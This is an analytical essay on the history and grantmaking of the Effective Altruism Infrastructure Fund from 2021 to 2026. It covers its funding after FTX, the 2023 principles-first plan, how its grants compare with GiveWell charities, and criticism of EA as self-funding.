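These views differ mainly over what the money would otherwise fund. If it would go to longtermist research that lacks enough good researchers, spending it elsewhere gives up little, and damage to the community's culture matters more. But Shlegeris himself says GiveWell's charities could use far more money, so a fund open to all causes always has a good alternative, which Hutchinson's test takes into account.

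In practice the managers relied on judgement. Daniel remembered only one cost-effectiveness calculation from the round, a rough one for a children's book about human progress. Shlegeris didn't usually forecast what a grant would achieve, because he found it hard to define success in advance.

### How many grants might do harm?

One fund manager's immediate guess was that close to half of grantees would turn out to have made the world worse, if an all-knowing observer counted every effect, however small or distant. The manager would have said the same of almost any action, and still expected the grants as a whole to do good. For example, if half the grants each did one unit of harm and the other half each did three units of good, the average grant would do one unit of good.

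Vollmer's narrower estimate was that 5–20% of applications, excluding those rejected at a glance, looked harmful in advance. He counted drawing people away from better work as a harm, but not spending the fund's money. Most of the projects he rejected simply seemed unlikely to achieve much.

Vollmer trusted group decisions more than any one person's judgement, including his own, and recalled harmful grants that discussion and voting had stopped. Aird later wrote that usually only about two people voted on an application, and that the evaluating manager's recommendation usually stood. Group review was therefore a weaker check than one would expect from a committee of four or five.

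### A second longtermist fund?

Some donors thought the EA Infrastructure Fund was straying from its purpose. It had given $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works to make the UK better prepared for extreme risks, and $88,557 to Jakob Lohmar for a doctoral thesis on longtermism. One donor felt that grants like these belonged with its sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and was slightly less likely to give again. The donor withdrew the complaint after rereading the Infrastructure Fund's remit and seeing how broad it was.

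Michael Plant, whose Happier Lives Institute had received money from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), worried that the fund might become a "secondary LTFF", meaning a second Long-Term Future Fund. He saw no sign of this yet, but the fund's managers were keen longtermists. He asked them to imagine having $100,000 left and two applicants who each needed all of it. Only EAIF could support the first, while the second did more good per dollar but could get the money from another of the funds. Plant thought the managers had to choose the first, because donors expected each fund to keep to its own area.

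Vollmer found the case unrealistic because he did not expect money to run short in this way. If it did, he would probably split the money and look for other funders for both projects. He also thought managers should mostly follow their own judgement within a broad remit, and that many donors wanted this. Hutchinson defended the grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as a way of getting policymakers to use EA principles. She also intended to support work on present problems.

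Another commenter, Larks, compared overlapping funds to an ice-cream shop that sells only mixed flavours. Larks argued that separate funds let donors choose their own mixture, while overlap penalises donors who want to support only one cause. Someone replied with the example of a charity that spends $1 and raises 90 cents for each of three causes. A donor who cares about only one cause would lose ten cents by paying the whole dollar, but if three donors, each supporting a different cause, split the dollar, each would pay about 33 cents and raise 90 cents for their cause.

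Daniel doubted that anyone could separate meta work from longtermism, since many staff at organizations such as 80,000 Hours were longtermists. He also argued that because good applications were scarcer than money, the fund should put somewhat less weight on pleasing donors than other charities might, as long as it kept its promises about money already given. Donors who disliked the mix of meta and longtermist work therefore had little influence while money was plentiful.

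### The boom and the collapse of FTX

During the June session, Daniel warned that some of the longtermist money was "absurdly volatile" and mentioned recent cryptocurrency fortunes. The largest belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, led by Beckstead, who had once run EAIF's predecessor alone. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, about eighty times what EAIF had granted in its first round under the new committee. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the Future Fund's team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

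For most of 2022, the case for sending small donations to EAIF was even weaker than Shlegeris had thought, because applicants had another very rich funder. His "only slightly real" judgment depended on funders nearly always saying yes, and the bankruptcy removed one of the biggest. The bankruptcy did not show that the managers had misjudged the applications they saw in 2021, but they had treated money as plentiful when setting their bar, and much of that money depended on the price of a few risky assets.

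In Vollmer's model, if funding falls by half, the dollar value of another useful person also halves, so the $30 million in the earlier example becomes $15 million. If recruiting during the boom has also increased the supply of talent by 50%, the figure drops to $10 million. Successful meta work can therefore make further recruiting less valuable and fundraising more valuable, even if nobody's fortune collapses.

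In 2021, Shlegeris and Hutchinson said they would have approved few or no extra grants even if the EA Infrastructure Fund had held $5 million or more. But by January 2024, the fund was telling donors that a lack of money was leaving many great projects unfunded or underfunded. It had a reason to stress the shortage, since it was asking for donations.

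## A narrower aim and scarcer money, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that survived the FTX collapse and is now called Coefficient Giving, supplied more than 80% of EAIF's money in 2022. In 2023 the two began to separate, partly to diversify EA's funding. Daniel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, stepped down as EAIF's chair. Open Philanthropy stopped making direct grants to the fund and instead offered to add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave by the end of January 2024.

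EAIF now had to persuade ordinary donors. That autumn EA Funds wanted to raise $5 million for EAIF's next six months and already had about $1.5 million in reserves or pledges. To show what more money would buy, it published fictional grants modelled on real ones. With only $100,000, EAIF might support a good podcast and send a promising biology student on a think tank's course about threats such as dangerous pathogens. With $5 million, it might also pay someone to start raising money in Singapore for global health charities. EAIF would need to raise about $10 million before it would consider giving $500,000 to an organisation that compares causes.

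### The principles-first plan

In December 2023 Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, proposed a narrower aim for EAIF. In *EA Infrastructure Fund’s Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Parikh and Zhang (2023) counted 499 grants worth $18.9 million since the start of 2020 and described the goal behind them as "conceptually confused". EAIF had paid for local groups and podcasts, but also for AI safety retreats, rationality meetups and new global health projects that fitted no other fund. Its managers had to decide, for example, whether a career helping people now was more valuable than one aimed at the far future. Parikh found it hard to tell how well the fund was doing, and he expected small donors, who have less time than a foundation, to find it even harder.

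EAIF planned to concentrate on principles-first EA, which means building a community of people who want to do as much good as possible, count everyone's welfare equally and care how many they help, without presupposing which cause matters most. It would fund research that compares causes, communities built on these principles, and tools that help people reason, such as prediction markets. It would stop funding AI safety groups, global health student clubs and fundraisers that collect only for global health charities. Parikh and Zhang told people doing such work to apply to a fund for their cause.

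The new scope excluded the biology student's course, one of the first things EAIF would have paid for in the autumn, and included the $500,000 research organisation, which had been among the last, so the fund was not just cutting its weakest grants. The boundary was unclear. When a commenter asked about a student who was 75% likely to work on biological risks and 25% likely to work on global health, the off-the-cuff reply was that this student should probably apply to EAIF after all. The fund preferred not to publish exact criteria because it feared that applicants would tailor themselves to them.

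### What the fund would now multiply

A bednet fundraiser or a course for AI safety researchers brings more money or labour to a cause that someone has already chosen. Principles-first work should instead produce more people who choose causes for themselves, and help them choose well. Parikh thought EA had focused too much on recruitment and neglected its role as a beacon for thoughtful, selfless people, though he allowed that a recruiting movement might do more good. He also thought EA had lately done little to identify new problems.

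Here is an invented example of how the change could do more good. A cause-specific group gets 100 people into jobs in one field. A principles-first group costs the same, and there is a 20% chance that another field is three times as valuable and that the group's members notice and move there. Each member in a job then does 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times as much good on average as someone from the cause-specific group, so the principles-first group needs only 72 people in jobs to do better. If its members never move, it needs more than 100.

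The following month, donors could question the managers in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, hosted by guest manager Tom Barnes. One questioner could not find any grant from the past year that seemed likely to help EA notice what to work on. A manager thought this was roughly right. Such research takes years to pay off, may lead nowhere, and matters only if enough people act on it. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) soon reported one grant of this kind, $168,000 for Rethink Priorities to improve a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of different causes. The grant would break even if the model made $1.68 million of other people's giving 10% more effective.

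Parikh and Zhang also proposed some metrics. If the fund was working well, they expected to see improvements in:

- the number of people who use EA principles to make large decisions in their lives
- the number who can explain what divides longtermists from neartermists, and people who help humans from people who help animals
- the number in jobs that do a lot of good according to a range of credible moral views
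- the number who are meaningfully involved in the EA community
- the quality of discussion on EA's online platforms
- the calibre of people at EA conferences.

Only the third metric comes close to counting direct work. In the comments, a defender of the plan argued that judging a community by lives saved or money donated would favour one worldview and might be unhealthy in the long run. This is a fair reason to avoid those measures, but it leaves a donor with metrics that could all improve without anyone outside EA being better off, and without any help from EAIF. *Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reports that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025. That looks like progress on the fourth metric, but it is not evidence about EAIF's grants.

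The metrics remained proposals. Later in 2024 Harri Besceli, who had joined as a fund manager, wrote that the team was no longer working on the vision. He was torn about this, but preferred to spend the time learning what the community needed and looking for projects. The plan had moved EAIF away from work with a short chain to direct impact, such as raising money for bednets, and towards promoting EA in general. Hurford thought the meta trap was most dangerous for general promotion of this kind.

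### Global health fundraisers lose a funder

A commenter named Jason pointed out that the plan treated causes unequally. AI safety and animal welfare groups could turn to EAIF's sister funds, but the Global Health and Development Fund was not accepting applications. That fund worked closely with GiveWell and mostly made larger grants to established organisations. Someone starting a fundraiser for global health therefore had no obvious place to apply. Jason suggested opening the fund to such applicants, letting donors earmark money within EAIF, or phasing out the old grants more slowly.

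Linch Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem with the plan. But he thought many donors to the global health fund would feel betrayed if much of their money went to "ambiguously meta activities". It had also been hard to find grantmakers who wanted to evaluate such work. He thought some fund should eventually do it, and he liked the idea of a slower exit.

Zhang explained why neither fund was ready to do the work but did not say whether it was worth doing. Another commenter in the thread doubted that it could compete with giving to GiveWell's charities. The commenter argued that junior jobs in global health were mostly unexciting for people in rich countries, that Open Philanthropy already supported new fundraisers, and that new charities had seldom beaten GiveWell's best.

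Jason replied that a new charity need not beat GiveWell's top charities. Suppose it attracts $1 million a year that would otherwise go to useless charities, and does half as much good per dollar as a GiveWell top charity. It then does as much good each year as $500,000 donated to the top charity, enough to make up for a start-up grant of $170,000 in about four months. Even if only one such charity in ten succeeds, it makes up for all ten grants in less than four years. The argument is sound as long as the new charity doesn't take its donors from equally good ones, which is hard to check in advance.

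The gap has since narrowed. In the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced that it was nearly tripling the funding available for effective giving and careers. This helps fundraisers, but Jason objected in 2023 that leaving them to Open Philanthropy would mean relying on one large institution again.

### Is an EAIF grant better than a GiveWell grant?

A questioner at the January 2024 session asked why a dollar would do more good at EAIF than at a GiveWell top charity. A manager gave a crude example in which a $1,000 grant leads one new person to pledge 1% of a $50,000 salary for ten years. That would send $5,000 to GiveWell's charities, five times the size of the grant. The manager said that people should be suspicious of such calculations and often discount them heavily, but thought that some version of the argument held for a number of EAIF's projects.

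Whether the grant raises more than it costs depends on the size of the discount. Suppose the new donor would have given half the money anyway and stops after five years, by which time most of Giving What We Can's pledgers have stopped recording donations. The $5,000 then falls to $1,250, and discounting at 12% a year leaves about $900, slightly less than the grant.

Someone else asked what share of past grants had been "wins", meaning at least as cost-effective as a typical grant to a GiveWell charity. The manager answered that EAIF had no systematic way to class grants as wins or losses, and that any comparison would be subjective. GiveWell looks for health projects with a high chance of success and results that it can check fairly soon. EAIF makes riskier grants and hopes that a few big successes will pay for the rest. The manager's personal view was still that the average EAIF grant was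 likely to do more good than a typical GiveWell grant, for two reasons:

1. Many EAIF grants would turn out to raise more than a dollar for GiveWell's charities per dollar spent, if someone evaluated them that way.
2. There are better ways to help people alive today than GiveWell's charities, and better ones still in animal welfare and work on the long-term future. Many EAIF grantees support those too.

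The first reason applies to only part of what EAIF funds. According to Besceli, fundraising for effective charities received 9% of its grant money in 2024, EA groups 26%, research 18%, and community services and infrastructure 29%. Student groups may also produce donors, but the manager gave no figures for them.

The second reason favours other causes rather than meta work. Suppose a dollar given to EAIF produces only 50 cents' worth of animal welfare work, and that such work is four times as valuable as GiveWell's. A dollar to EAIF then does twice as much good as a dollar to GiveWell. But a donor who believes this should give to animal welfare directly, which would do twice as much good as giving to EAIF. A gift to EAIF is justified only if EAIF's multiplier is above 1 within the causes the donor already thinks best.

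An average can also mislead when a fund relies on rare successes. EAIF made 40 grants in 2024. If they were all the same size, and 39 did half as much good as a GiveWell grant while one did 25 times as much, the average would be 1.1 times GiveWell's. Without that success, it would be 0.5 times. Only following up the grants would show whether the success had happened.

The managers had some informal checks. Grantees filled in a short form after six months, and those who applied again had to report what they had achieved. One manager would read about a project and guess what it was worth before looking at its cost. The first two checks rely on grantees' own reports, and the third happens before the work begins. The same manager called the lack of proper evaluation a problem.

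In 2024 Besceli announced that Alex Barry was assessing the value of EAIF's past grants, and that the fund planned to publish a version of the results. Neither the fund's 2025 appeal for money nor its 2026 recruitment post cites any results from that assessment. The fund's own page lists five grants "with outstanding outcomes", such as $93,000 for the first paid chief executive of EA Australia, but it describes what the grants were for, not what they achieved.

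### How short of money was the fund?

EAIF made far fewer grants after the separation:

| Period | Grants | Total | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to June 2023 | 347 | $13.4 million | $8.9 million |
| 2024 | 40 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 2025, to late November | 34 | $2.4 million | $2.8 million (expected) |

When the managers appealed for donations in January 2024, about $2 million of Open Philanthropy's matching money was still unclaimed. A gift of $1 would therefore bring EAIF $3. But Open Philanthropy could spend the other $2 elsewhere, so the real value of the gift was:

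value of giving $1 = 3 × (good done by $1 at EAIF) − 2 × (good done by Open Philanthropy's last $1)

If Open Philanthropy's matching money would do as much good per dollar elsewhere as at EAIF, the match adds nothing. If it would do 50% more good elsewhere, the gift achieves nothing, and if it would do half as much, a $1 gift does as much good as $2 given to EAIF without a match. Parikh and Zhang noted in their appeal that the match was less good than it sounded for this reason.

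By spring the fund had taken in $3.2 million over nine months, including matching money, and held $2.3 million. In December 2024 Jamie Harris, another manager, announced that EAIF "isn't currently funding-constrained" and invited applications, including some for over $500,000. He had met people with promising projects who didn't know they could apply. He particularly wanted applications from fundraisers who would seek donors outside EA, because there was less money in EA after FTX and many projects depended on Open Philanthropy. The fund had more money than it could spend on strong applications within its scope, much as in 2021. It was also short of staff time, with Besceli working about 20 hours a week for EAIF earlier that year and most of the other managers about five.

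The shortage returned within months. Giving What We Can notes that EAIF increased its grantmaking significantly at the start of 2025 and then reported that it was short of funding. Recent grants included $280,265 for Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very rich donors, and $52,500 to free a professor from teaching so they could work on an EA textbook. In late November the fund held $1.3 million and expected to grant $0.4 million of it by the end of the year. It would need $1.9 million in new donations to grant as much in 2026 as the $2.8 million it expected to grant in 2025.

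An extra donation in December 2024 would probably have stayed in reserve for a while, whereas a year later it might have kept the fund from raising its bar for grants. It is unclear how much good that would do. Besceli expected the split between areas to stay about the same whether EAIF granted $1 million or $4 million in 2026. Donors could infer from this what kind of work they would support, but not how good the last grants would be, which EA Funds had tried to illustrate in 2023.

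Giving What We Can accepts donations for EAIF but no longer recommends it. It recommends only funds run by grantmakers it has investigated, and it has looked into EA Funds' work on animals and catastrophic risks but not on infrastructure.

### Back to CEA

EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025. In *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds*, CEA asked for someone who could move at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Loïc Watine took the job in January 2026. Three months later, in an EA Funds post, he said he wanted a full-time head for EAIF, citing the Animal Welfare Fund as a model. Under a full-time leader, that fund had grown from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million in just over a year.

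Watine argued that when meta work goes well, "the returns compound across the whole ecosystem". A fundraising platform can redirect millions of dollars, good research can change what the community works on, and a local group can shape someone's whole career. These are examples of leverage, but returns compound only when they add to whatever produced them. A donation to a bednet charity protects children but doesn't generate more donations, whereas an organiser who recruits other organisers does produce compounding returns. If each generation of organisers recruits half its own number, one organiser eventually leads to two in total, counting the original. If each generation recruits more than its own number, the total keeps growing, but the world benefits only if enough of them leave recruiting for direct work. Watine gave no figures for these effects.

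Watine called EAIF's focus an open question, and left it to the new head to decide which grants to prioritise and what "a compelling case to donors" would look like. CEA, the fund's parent, runs events, courses and groups, and he decided that EAIF should pay for work that CEA would not prioritise itself. But the new head will also run CEA's own grants to national and local EA groups, so one person will oversee two sources of money for community building. Watine argued in the same post that the field benefits from having several sources.

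Applications to head the fund were first due in April. The *Opportunities Board* on EA's main website later gave a deadline of 11 August, and an advertisement for the post was still online in late November. In that advertisement, *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) argues that without EAIF, some research comparing causes, some communication about EA's principles and some small early projects would probably go unsupported. Donors should care about that kind of claim, but CEA does not name any projects that other funders had turned down. Besceli had promised a payout report in late 2025. A year later, the latest report on the fund's page was still from the second quarter of 2024.

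In August 2026 EA Funds also replaced EAIF's sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head and plans to report every quarter. AI safety groups that EAIF turns away can still apply there, but the biology student from 2023 probably can't, because the fund supports work on biological risks only where it overlaps with AI.

The new fund's team expects very large donations from people who have made fortunes in AI, citing an estimate of $37–100 billion a year. They argue that organisations able to use the money will then be scarcer than the money. If they are right, EAIF should put more into helping people start projects and less into fundraising. But large fortunes also seemed secure in early 2022, and EAIF is short of money it can spend now.

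### Does EA mostly fund itself?

In November 2026 Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin that EA had become mainly a way of supporting an insular community around the tech industry. He cited Coefficient Giving's spending. By his count, nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health. He thinks that AI safety is neither solvable at present nor short of money, and that the spending mostly supports a circle of EA researchers and activists through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

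Those are not EAIF's grants. The $2.8 million EAIF expected to give in 2025 is about a third of one percent of Coefficient Giving's total. Davis also confuses the people who receive the money with the people who benefit from the work. A researcher who belongs to the EA community may still make AI safer for everyone, just as a bednet charity that employs effective altruists may still help people outside the community. If the research is useless, the direct work has failed, and that would be a reason to fund something else whether or not the researchers knew each other.

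The charge fits EAIF better in one respect, because supporting the EA community is its purpose. In 2024, groups and community services received more than half its money. One grant of $50,000 went to Rethink Wellbeing for a mental health programme for about 175 effective altruists. According to the grant description, the programme would produce gains worth about 30 full-time workers a year, which would require each participant to become about 17% more productive. Even a 1% gain would add nearly two years of work, which is cheap at $50,000. But outsiders benefit only if the participants' work reaches them, and some participants may run services for other effective altruists.

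In the 2024 post, Harris invited projects to reduce groupthink in EA, such as training people to form their own views. A former member of the community replied that training would not help while a few funders controlled people's careers, because anyone who needed another grant had every reason to stick to the popular view. Harris asked whether finding more funders would help. The former member thought it would, though perhaps not enough, and planned to become financially independent of EA instead.
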